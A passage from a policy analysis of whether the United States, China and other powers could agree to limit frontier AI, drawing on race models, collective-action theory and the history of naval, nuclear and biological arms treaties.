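| 5 | 92% | 86% | 77% |

Correlation between partners' behavior helps a little, but tolerance for defection helps much more. If a deal with two partners can survive one defection, a state needs less trust in each partner than it would in a deal with only one.

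Whether a deal can survive a defector depends on who defects. A ceiling on AI capability would fail if China broke it, but for now it would survive if Brazil did. An agreement between the United States, China, India, Brazil and Russia would have ten pairs of members, but for the next few years the US decision to hold back would depend mainly on how far it trusted China. The 92 per cent figure would apply only if five US partners could each take the lead.

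### Free-riding on caution

Some states may leave restraint to others. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that larger groups fall further short of providing things that benefit all their members. A member that helps provide such a benefit cannot keep the others from enjoying it, so it stops contributing once its own share of the benefit is worth less than what it gives up.

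Catastrophic risk differs from Olson's usual cases, because each state would lose everything in an extinction however many other states there were. But as the number of states grows, any one of them can remove less of the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* likens it to a game of global Russian roulette when several competing powers each accept a high risk of losing control. If two powers built ASI, each with an independent 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, the total risk would be 28 per cent, and either power could cut it by 13 points by holding back. With six powers, the total would be 62 per cent, but one power could cut it by only 7 points. Six powers would therefore have more to gain from an agreement than two, but each would have less reason to hold back without one.

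These figures apply only if all the powers go on to build ASI. If the first ASI ended the race, as Roussel and colleagues assume in their model, the risk would stay at 15 per cent however many states took part. They acknowledge that a losing state might still build its own ASI afterwards.

### Three powers cannot each match the other two

Two rivals can agree to be equal, but three cannot each be as strong as the other two combined. If A has as much as B and C together, and B has as much as A and C together, then C must have nothing. Naval negotiators faced this problem between the world wars.

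Suppose the United States, China and a joint European project accepted the same limit on the number of AI chips. Each would face a possible coalition of the other two, with twice as many chips as it had. If one asked for a higher limit to protect itself, the others would feel less safe.

The danger depends on who might join whom, which is hard to predict. Waltz (2000) argued that uncertainty about relative strength multiplies as the number of states grows, and that the strength and unity of coalitions are hard to estimate. Three powers can split into two camps in three ways, and six powers can do so in 31. A state could lose its security because a partner changed sides, even if no one built a new data centre. By Deutsch and Singer's reasoning, though, shifting alliances also have a benefit, because a government that may need a rival's help next year has reason not to make a permanent enemy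 of it.

A ceiling on capability would suffer less from the parity problem than a limit on chips. If two allied states' models had stopped at the same level, combining their resources would not give them a more capable model, though they could run more copies, and could pool their chips if the agreement collapsed. Three-way parity is also a future problem, since no coalition can currently match the United States, which has more AI computing power than everyone else combined.

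### Adding teams to a race

Armstrong and colleagues calculated how adding teams to a race to build the first AI affects safety. In their model, teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and *μ*, while safety runs from 0 to 1. A team can gain a lot by cutting safety when *μ* is low, but capability usually decides the winner when *μ* is high.

If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, each of *n* teams has the same 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth *se*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so the gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which is *ε*/*n*. These balance when

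*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

Safety falls as the number of teams grows because each team is less likely to win, and so bears less of the risk it creates by cutting corners. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the teams take no risks when *μ* is at least *en*.

The model has two other versions. In one, each team knows only its own capability, and in the other, all capabilities are public. At an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

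| What teams know | *μ* = 1, two teams | *μ* = 1, five teams | *μ* = 5, two teams | *μ* = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The one exception is that five teams are safer than two when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. A team that knows its capability is *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so only weak teams take risks. At *μ* = 5, a team takes risks if its capability is below 1.5 in a race of two, or below 3 in a race of five. But the best of five teams falls below its threshold only 8 per cent of the time, compared with about 9 per cent for the better of two. The five-team winner also takes smaller risks on average.

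This exception barely weakens the pessimists' case. With these settings, five teams are safer than two only when *μ* exceeds about 3.8, by which point the risk has already fallen to about 5 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues also did not recommend splitting teams up, because the new teams would have to forget what they knew of one another's capabilities.

The version with public capabilities is probably closest to the position of the United States and China, whose released AI models anyone can compare. In this version, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second-placed team. Extra teams cause harm because one of them may be close to the leader. A team known to be far behind changes nothing, so the model gives little reason to fear that India's entry would make the leaders more reckless now.

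Roussel and colleagues used two players because computing power and talent are so concentrated, and expect that additional players would leave less room for a rational moratorium. Extending their formula to *n* equally matched states confirms this. If the others pause, a state should join them when

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − 1/*n*) − 1

With the settings used earlier, the required *C* rises from 0.76 for two states to 1.35 for three and 1.93 for six, where *C* is the harm from losing control on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. A state with more equally capable rivals is less likely to win if everyone pauses, so it has more to gain by racing. But if the third state is far behind, with a capability gap of 1, the required *C* for the two leaders stays at about 0.76.

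Armstrong and colleagues think the most helpful step would be to encourage teams to merge, which would reduce the number of racers. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a single global AI project as one way to move on from a restraint agreement. With such a project, developers who say they would like to slow down could spend more on safety without being overtaken. But it might require unprecedented coordination between governments, which would have to agree on far more than a limit, and the project could become powerful relative to any single member.

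### Can Washington and Beijing bring their allies along?

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that favours an international halt. He argues that the United States and China could plausibly build an agreement between themselves at present and each bring in its own allies. That would be harder if AI development spread to more countries, or if the world became more multipolar and fewer states clearly sided with either power.

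Barnett considers such geopolitical changes difficult to reverse. He thinks they would make it harder for governments to track AI chips, make states more likely to refuse inspections, and make threats against violators less credible. He thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might deal with a few states that refused to cooperate, but the agreement could fail if those states held enough untracked chips for a large training run.

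The second of Barnett's developments has already partly happened. India belongs both to the Quad, with the United States, Japan and Australia, and to BRICS, which includes China and Russia. The United Arab Emirates joined BRICS in 2024 while working with Microsoft on its national cloud. Neither Washington nor Beijing could simply sign an agreement on behalf of such countries.

It matters which countries drift away, though. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, the main chip suppliers, depend on the United States for much of their security, so Washington can probably still bring them in. The Gulf states are a more immediate concern because they already host large numbers of chips and have good relations with both sides. Barnett warns that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, although most AI chips are still in American data centres.

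### Small groups that gain enough

Olson's theory also explains how a few powers can succeed without the rest. A group will probably provide itself with a shared benefit if one member gains enough from it to make it worth providing alone. Olson called such a group "privileged", according to Wikisum, a collection of study notes. Groups with very unequal members have the best chance, because the largest member has so much at stake. However, that member contributes more than its share while the others free-ride, and it still provides less than would be best for the whole group.

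Scholars applied this idea to the world economy in hegemonic stability theory, which holds that cooperation needs one dominant state to pay for it or impose it. If so, the decline of American dominance would be bad for any agreement. In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, Snidal (1985) replied that the theory works only if states cannot act together. He used simple models to show that states can be better off as a group, with benefits distributed more fairly, after the dominant state declines.

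For example, suppose a shared benefit costs 8 and is worth 10 to the strongest state and 3 to the next. The strongest state will pay for all of it. If that state declines and the second rises until the benefit is worth 6 to the first and 5 to the second, neither will pay for it alone. But the benefit is worth 11 to them together, so they can share the cost and both come out ahead. They may even choose to provide more than before, because they can now take both states' gains into account.

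AI restraint resembles the later stage of this example. The United States cannot secure it by stopping on its own, because China would carry on. The two countries could secure it together, even without help from anyone else, if each preferred joint restraint to a race. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, accordingly starts with only the United States and China on its governing council, arguing that having few parties keeps the agreement flexible.

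The reply fails if an outsider can take what the members give up. Olson distinguished between benefits that outsiders can share without leaving less for anyone else and benefits that are fixed in amount. Companies that agree to restrict their output and keep prices high seek the fixed kind. A company that stays out can expand and take their customers, so nearly every company has to join, and the last to join can demand a large part of the gains.

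Restraint on AI creates both a benefit that all countries share and a prize that they compete for. Brazil would be safer from a runaway ASI if the United States and China stopped, and protecting Brazil would require nothing more of them. But a third builder could take their place at the frontier. If a joint European project came close to the frontier, it could demand chips, money or a share in running the agreement as a condition of joining. The number of free-riders therefore matters much less than the number of possible holdouts.

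Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* that international arrangements are easier to maintain than to create, and can last under conditions in which they could not have been created. A deal between two builders could therefore survive into a multipolar period, which is a reason to reach one while there are only two. A new builder would still need some reason to join.

### Traders, mediators and enforcers

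More parties also make possible some bargains that two states could not strike. If A wants something from B, B wants something from C, and C wants something from A, the three can trade even though no two of them could. China, for instance, might accept limits that the United States wants in return for investment and energy from the Gulf states, which might in turn want American chips. But such a deal involves more promises, and any one of the three could make it collapse.

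States that belong to neither camp can help rivals talk. Wayman says they can provide a neutral place to meet, propose terms that neither side could accept from the other, and rule on disputes. In 1968, the United States and North Vietnam agreed to hold peace talks in Paris. A mediator with ties to both Washington and Beijing might also be able to certify that each was complying. But ties that cut across rival camps can be used to divide them. Wayman's example is the Soviet Union, which won influence in the Arab world by arming states against Israel. A middle power courted by both AI leaders could likewise profit from their rivalry and have little wish to end it.

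Third powers can also punish cheating. In a deal between two states, the victim's main threat is to start racing again, which also hurts the victim. If a third state supplies chips, it can stop selling them to the cheater while the victim continues to hold back. In the stag hunt, a penalty that cut the value of racing alone from 3 to 2 would lower the confidence a state needs from two thirds to a half. With two partners, either of which could spoil the deal, a state would then need 71 per cent confidence in each instead of 82. That is still more than the 67 per cent it needs with one partner and no penalty, so the penalty offsets most, but not all, of the difficulty of adding a second partner.

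The states enforcing restraint also have to cooperate with each other. The political scientist Daniel Drezner identified two problems with economic sanctions, one between the sanctioning states and their target and another among the sanctioning states. A coalition can fail because companies evade the sanctions or because a government quietly stops applying them. The deal that holds a coalition together can also leave it no room to compromise with the target. A refusal to sell AI chips would be easier to sustain than most sanctions while TSMC has no substitute. A refusal to sell memory chips would be harder to sustain, because South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung compete with each other, and each would be tempted to take the orders the other had turned down.

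## How these powers have treated earlier arms agreements

The United States, China, India, Brazil and Russia have each refused, broken or left at least one agreement under which they and other countries would give up weapons or the option of building them. Other agreements lasted for decades, sometimes between governments that trusted each other very little.

### Five navies and a fixed ratio

In 1921, navies measured their strength in battleships, and the United States, Britain and Japan were planning fleets they could hardly afford. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 15 unfinished ships and 15 older ones if the others made cuts too. Five powers signed a treaty in February 1922, and the United States gave up the most tonnage. Michael Krepon calculates in *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) that the three largest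 powers together gave up nearly 1.8 million tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers).

The first two columns below show the limits set in the text printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). The last column shows the heavy cruiser limits that three of the powers added in London in 1930.

| Tons allowed | Capital ships, 1922 | Aircraft carriers, 1922 | Heavy cruisers, 1930 |
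|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 180,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 146,800 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 108,400 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | No limit agreed |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | No limit agreed |

Each party to the Washington Naval Treaty had to tell the others when it began building a capital ship or carrier and how large the ship would be, but nobody could inspect another country's shipyards. Hiding a 35,000-ton battleship would have been difficult anyway. Misreporting a cruiser's weight was easier, and both Japan and Italy built cruisers above the treaty's limit.

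Costlow (2022) argues in *Five Arms Control Lessons* that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 mostly confirmed what governments had already decided. Britain had been planning since 1919 on the assumption that it would fight no great war for ten years. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, wanted to drop his building programme because Japan could not pay for it. Japan's navy also feared American shipyards. It considered a fleet 70 per cent as large as the American one essential, but accepted 60 per cent because it knew it would lose an open race.

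Those ten percentage points mattered because Japanese planners believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific had to be 50 per cent stronger than the defender. If Japan had 70 per cent of American strength, the American fleet would be 43 per cent stronger than Japan's, which was not enough to attack. At 60 per cent, it would be 67 per cent stronger. In return, the treaty froze fortifications on many Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines, which made it hard for the American fleet to operate near Japan.

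The Washington treaty of 1922 limited capital ships, and those limits held for over a decade, but competition moved to smaller warships. Each country could build as many of these as it liked, provided that none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than eight inches. Japan built fast, heavily armed cruisers that its navy meant as substitutes for battleships. The London treaty of 1930 partly closed this gap by limiting cruiser tonnage. It allowed Japan 60 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers and 70 per cent in light ones, according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*. France and Italy did not accept these limits, so Britain, the United States and Japan kept a right to exceed them if shipbuilding by a country outside the limits threatened their security.

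Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the Washington treaty. Its ambassador explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government wanted to abolish the ratio system. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none would. Under the treaty's terms, notice from one country ended it for all five members two years later.

Costlow also blames the treaty for leaving the United States and Britain unprepared for war with Japan, because politicians put off building ships that the next agreement might ban. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in London, blamed Congress and the president instead. Stimson has the better case, because the United States did not build up to the tonnage the treaties allowed, and Costlow himself says that arms control mostly reflects choices governments have already made.

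A limit on AI training could push competition elsewhere in the same way. Developers could stay below it while improving their algorithms or using more computation each time a model runs. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* tries to prevent this. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ often used to define frontier models, and require approval for those above 10²². It would also restrict research into better algorithms, though these are much easier to hide than cruisers.

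An AI agreement would also need revising much more often. The naval powers planned a conference after eight years to consider technical developments. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations at the start would take about 1.5 × 10²² after eight years, far below the threshold for the draft treaty's ban.

The United States had far more industrial capacity than Japan in 1921, and it has far more computing power than China now. Japan signed because it expected to fall further behind. China might sign unequal limits on chips for the same reason, but Wu Hequan's forecast of a rising Chinese share suggests that some in Beijing expect to catch up. The Japanese precedent is also discouraging for the stronger side, because Japan left the treaty once it thought it could do better alone.

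### India and a treaty with two tiers

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, allows the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China to keep their nuclear weapons because they had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that those five countries will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

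India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb in 1964. The treaty's cut-off date therefore gave China a permanent right to a weapon that India would have to forgo. Indian governments objected to the inequality as well as the danger. Jaswant Singh, later India's foreign minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid".

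In May 1974, India exploded what it called a peaceful device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian purposes. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, and the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls. India could get much less foreign nuclear technology but continued its nuclear program. It tested five more devices in May 1998, and Pakistan tested its own within weeks. The United States imposed sanctions but lifted most of them by the end of 2001.

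In September 2008, the Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule against selling to countries that do not accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. India agreed to separate its civilian and military programmes, to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection, and to continue a voluntary halt to testing. It still has not signed the NPT. After 34 years, it had obtained much of the trade that members get while keeping its bombs. Some Brazilian officials have since complained that Brazil gained little by joining the treaty, while India stayed out and still won a special relationship with Washington.

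India did join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the same weapons for every member and allows international inspections. It declared a stockpile of about 1,000 tonnes of mustard agent in 1997 and finished destroying it in 2009. Chemical weapons were worth much less to India than nuclear ones, so the equal terms are not the only explanation. But the two cases suggest that India objected to who would keep the weapons rather than to inspection.

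India could see a ceiling on AI as similar to either treaty. If the United States and China also stopped at the ceiling, the rule would be the same for all. But if they could keep running systems that others were forbidden to build, India would have good reason to expect a second NPT. If India refused to join, it could face export controls. The history of the Suppliers Group suggests that these can delay a determined country for decades, as long as the suppliers don't decide that good relations with that country matter more than restraining it.

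### Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

Brazil and Argentina also rejected the NPT at first, as an attempt to disarm the unarmed. Both were under military rule for much of the 1970s and were learning to enrich uranium, a process that can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. Neither had a bomb, but each had reason to wonder whether the other was building one.

Argentina and Brazil built confidence in each other slowly. They settled a dispute over dams on a shared river in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. Argentina told Brazil in 1983 that it had enriched uranium, and Brazil told Argentina the same in 1987. By then both had civilian governments. A Brazilian delegation visited Argentina's enrichment plant in 1987, and an Argentine delegation visited Brazil's in 1988. By Kydd's test these were fairly costly signals, because each government showed its rival a plant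 it had worked on in secret.

On July 18, 1991, Argentina and Brazil renounced nuclear weapons and agreed to set up a joint inspection agency, ABACC. Each country's inspectors visit the other's facilities, where they audit records, count items, take samples, and check seals and cameras. According to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear threats, each country appoints two of the four commissioners who oversee the agency. Inspectors made 110 visits in 2011, 65 in Argentina and 45 in Brazil, and by 2018 they had made more than 3,000 since 1991. In its report for 2015, the agency found no sign that nuclear material had been diverted.

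A second agreement, in force since 1994, brought in the IAEA, which shares some of the work but draws its own conclusions. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, after both had accepted inspections on terms they negotiated as equals. The text of the IAEA agreement published by ABACC also preserves their right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination". Both countries therefore gave up using the technology for weapons but remained free to enrich uranium.

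Secrecy still caused a dispute in 2004, when Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see its centrifuges in full, saying it had to protect its designs. The two sides took months to reach a compromise. Brazil's plan for a nuclear-powered submarine raises another difficulty, because the rules allow special arrangements for submarine fuel in place of ordinary inspections. Those arrangements may not be fully tested for some time. Petrov (2026) reported in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* that the vessel is now 13 years late.

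Brazil and Argentina show that two rivals can inspect each other's sensitive sites and keep doing so for 35 years. But they had similar programmes, neither had to give up a weapon or a lead, and no third country in the region threatened either of them. Their inspections also came at the end of their reconciliation, 11 years after their first nuclear agreement. The United States and China would have to start inspections much sooner, while they were still rivals.

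### The Soviet Union under two kinds of treaty

The Soviet Union is an unusually direct test of inspections, because in the late 1980s its government was cheating on a treaty without inspections while obeying one with many.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons for all its members on equal terms, but it did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet leaders signed the convention and then expanded their biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian research. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Western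 governments learned the programme's size from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected in 1989.

The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention because violations were hard to prove and some of those involved thought the Americans were cheating too, not because it faced too many partners or unequal terms. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, said after he moved to the United States that he had believed the Americans were cheating. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969, but it could not prove that without inspections.

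In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had more of these missiles, so it destroyed 1,846 while the United States destroyed 846. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice and continuously monitored the gates of a missile factory in each country.

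START I, signed in 1991, extended this approach to long-range weapons. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers carrying 6,000 warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules. The two sides carried out more than a thousand inspections before it expired in 2009, and both met its limits. START I also survived an increase from two parties to five. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had Soviet warheads on their territory when the Soviet Union collapsed, and all three joined the treaty and gave them up.

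This comparison is imperfect because missiles are large and countable, while a laboratory making weapons can look much like one making vaccines. Inspectors would therefore have had a harder job under the biological convention. American, British and Russian officials tried visiting one another's biological sites in the 1990s, but the effort collapsed in disputes over access. Large AI data centres, like missiles, are easy to find. But as with biological laboratories, inspectors cannot tell from outside what the chips are doing, and a finished model fits on a few disks.

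Ukraine's experience is a warning to any country thinking of giving up a capability in return for a promise. In 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain pledged to respect Ukraine's borders as it gave up its nuclear warheads. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Ukraine had never had full control of the weapons, so keeping them might not have protected it. But a middle power that the great powers ask to forgo AI will remember that those assurances did not prevent either attack.

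### China and the missile treaty it never joined

China was not a party to the INF Treaty. In 1987 its missile force was small, and neither superpower insisted on including China. Over the next three decades, China built hundreds of missiles of the kinds the treaty banned for Washington and Moscow. In 2017, Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95 per cent of China's missile force would have violated the treaty if China had been a party.

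Russia was the first to object to nearby countries acquiring missiles that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty denied to it and the United States. President Vladimir Putin complained about this in 2007, and that year Moscow and Washington jointly called on other states to join the ban. No state with an important missile programme did. The right to carry out inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001. Russia meanwhile developed a new cruise missile, the 9M729, which the United States concluded had flown to forbidden ranges. Washington publicly accused Russia of a breach in 2014, and Russia denied it.

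The United States left the treaty in August 2019, giving the Russian missile as its legal grounds. When Donald Trump announced his plan to withdraw, in October 2018, he had also named China. It is hard to say how much each reason counted. The Russian breach alone might have been enough, and NATO supported the American accusation. But if China had not been a concern, the United States would have had a stronger reason to stay and press Russia to comply, because it had little need for such missiles in Europe. China was outside the treaty, and staying in it meant giving up weapons that American commanders wanted in Asia.

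China's absence made the INF Treaty less valuable to both members, but China broke no promise by staying out. Its refusal to join was also unsurprising. The United States and Russia had large numbers of missiles on submarines, ships and aircraft that the treaty did not cover, so China would have given up most of its missile force while the other two gave up much less.

China has resisted three-way limits on nuclear weapons for a similar reason, the small size of its arsenal, as Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) explains. In early 2025, independent estimates gave China about 600 warheads, the United States about 3,700 and Russia about 4,300. Equal limits at the American level would let China greatly expand its arsenal. A freeze at present levels would leave China where Japan was in 1922, but with a much worse ratio.

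### What followed New START

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023 it suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits.

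The treaty expired in February 2026. Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits while the two sides worked out a replacement. Trump rejected the offer and let the treaty lapse without trying to negotiate a successor, according to Daryl Kimball's editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026). The association campaigns for arms control, but its account matches Russian reporting. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted a new kind of agreement that included China.

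By August, Washington and Moscow were not discussing the subject at all, and a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

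On November 19, Trump, Xi and Putin held an unprecedented three-way summit in Shenzhen. Their joint text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It did not limit any weapon or mention AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that the leaders gave no timetable and that Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals. Kimball points out that the same three countries went further in 2022, when they joined Britain and France in endorsing the eventual goal of a world without nuclear weapons.

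China has traditionally refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts, but Xi's statement for the summit did not repeat that condition, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The omission is a small sign of movement, but weak evidence of a change in policy. Trump told Fox News that morning that when he asked China to stop building, it asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. Trump called this "a hard thing" to do, although by the 2025 estimates it would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads, still nearly three times as many as China.

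The United States, China and Russia have all stopped nuclear talks or inspections because of other disputes. The United States ended its strategic dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. China declined to follow up a November 2023 meeting with American officials because of arms sales to Taiwan. Russia suspended New START over Ukraine. Washington or Beijing could likewise call off the AI dialogue they agreed on in September 2026 because of a dispute over Taiwan or chips.

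### Agreements that the United States left

Besides the INF Treaty, the United States abandoned the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had limited American and Soviet missile defences since 1972. President George W. Bush withdrew in 2002 because he wanted defences against countries outside the treaty, such as North Korea and Iran. He did not cite a Russian violation as a reason. A year earlier, his administration had also rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that inspections would expose secrets without catching cheats.

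In 2018, Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement that Iran had reached with six powers in 2015, and reimposed sanctions. Iran had shipped out or diluted nearly all its enriched uranium and accepted unusually intrusive inspections, and the IAEA had repeatedly reported that it was keeping within the main limits. Iran began exceeding those limits in 2019. In 2020, the United States also left the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly over one another's territory to observe military forces, after accusing Russia of restricting flights. Russia withdrew in 2021.

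Most of these withdrawals were lawful, and the United States announced them. In one respect that makes them less damaging than the Soviet biological programme, because partners knew the United States had left. But inspections don't protect against a government that leaves openly, and a partner that has already made concessions may not be able to take them back. Senate approval has not prevented withdrawal either. Presidents left the ABM and INF treaties, which the Senate had approved, as well as the Iran deal, which it had not.

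A notice period helps only if the other parties can use the time. Japan gave two years' notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and the United States still built slowly. The INF and ABM treaties required six months' notice, and the NPT and New START required three months. A country that left an AI agreement and still had its chips could start a large training run on the day its obligations ended. It would be tempted to prepare in secret during the notice period, so inspections would matter most then.

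### Parties, inspections, terms and outsiders

The cases compare as follows.

| Agreement | Parties | Inspections | Terms | Rising outsider? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | 5 | None | Unequal | No, a rising member | Capital ship limits lasted until Japan left |
| NPT, 1968 | About 190 now | Of states without the bomb | Unequal | India, among others | Most members comply; India armed outside it |
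| Biological weapons, 1972 | Over 180 now | None | Equal | No | Huge secret Soviet breach |
| ABM, 1972 | 2 at first | Satellites only | Equal | North Korea, Iran | United States left in 2002 |
| INF, 1987 | 2 at first | Until 2001 | Equal | China | Russian breach; United States left in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 2, then 5 | Yes | Equal | No | Ran its full term |
| ABACC, 1991 | 2 | Yes, mutual | Equal | No | Still working |
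| New START, 2010 | 2 | Until 2020 | Equal | China | Expired with no successor |
| Iran, 2015 | 7 | Yes | Unequal | No | United States left in 2018 |

The number of parties does not predict well how these agreements turned out. Some agreements between two powers lasted and others failed, and most of the NPT's members have kept their promises. But the record cannot show that the number of parties does not matter, because it includes only agreements that governments signed. If having more powers mainly prevents agreements from being reached, those failures will be missing from the table, as is the three-way nuclear treaty that Washington has wanted for years.

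Agreements with inspections have a better record. While inspectors were visiting under the INF Treaty and START I, neither side found a breach serious enough to end either agreement. The largest deception came under a treaty that had no inspections, and Russia's forbidden missile came after the INF inspections had ended. The Iran deal shows that inspections cannot keep a government in an agreement it has decided to leave.

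Unequal terms can last for a long time when the weaker parties have no better option or get something they value. Such terms are vulnerable when a weaker country grows stronger, as Japan did, or believes that its security depends on refusing them, as India did. Brazil and Argentina negotiated equal terms between themselves before they accepted the unequal NPT. The Biological Weapons Convention set equal terms for its members, but equality alone achieved little.

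Several arms treaties ended partly because countries outside them were rising. The ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START were all agreements between Washington and Moscow, and in each case American leaders wanted freedom to respond to a country outside the treaty. START I, by contrast, ran its full term while China's arsenal was still small. The United States also had other reasons each time, but the pattern supports the concern that a deal between two AI powers could lose its value as a third one rises.

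An AI ceiling agreed now would resemble the INF Treaty in its early years, because two countries would be giving up something that no outsider yet has. About thirty years passed before China became a reason for the United States to leave that treaty. According to the draft treaty on ASI, if the United States and China halted development without global enforcement, the next closest developer would overtake them in a couple of years.

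## Whether differing values stand in the way

"Differing values" can mean at least four things, and a diplomat would have to deal with each differently. Many people who expect restraint to fail say that the powers are too different. The United States is a democracy, China is a one-party state, and each suspects that an AI built by the other would spread the other's idea of a good society. India also refused the nuclear treaty over a question of values, but its objection had nothing to do with democracy.

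### Four reasons to refuse

Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed on a ceiling on AI capability and invited India to join, and India refused.

India might object if the text included an ideal of political order, such as a clause defining safe AI by its contribution to social stability. The negotiators could delete the clause, because the ceiling would work just as well without it.

India might instead object that the terms treat nations unfairly, as it did with the nuclear treaty. The founders would then have to accept the same limit themselves, or give India access to their systems and a say in running the agreement, because deleting a clause about ideals would not help.

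A government might also think the danger is exaggerated. If it put the chance of losing control of ASI at 1 per cent, it would see little point in even the fairest ceiling. To be persuaded, it would need evidence it trusted, such as tests run by its own scientists.

Finally, India might share the founders' ideals, accept the terms as fair and believe in the danger, but expect the ceiling to cost Indian companies a lot of money. That is purely a conflict of interests, which the founders could settle with compensation or a threat.

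Conflicts over interests can be the easiest to settle, as a deal in the United Arab Emirates suggests. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an Emirati AI company, which also gained the use of Microsoft's cloud. In return, the Biden administration required G42 to get rid of equipment from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, as Jiang (2026) recounts in *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective*. The Emirates remained a monarchy, and neither side had to change its views on good government.

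### Losing to an ideological enemy

People who argue that differing values prevent restraint usually start with how bad it would be to lose an AI race. If the winner could impose its way of life on everyone else, losing to a country with opposed ideals would be worse than losing to a like-minded one.

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, enmity between teams represents differing values. When capabilities are public and the leading team is ahead by 0.1, halving enmity from its maximum lowers the chance of disaster from 90 to 80 per cent. At a fifth of the maximum the chance is 50 per cent, and at a tenth the leader can avoid all risk.

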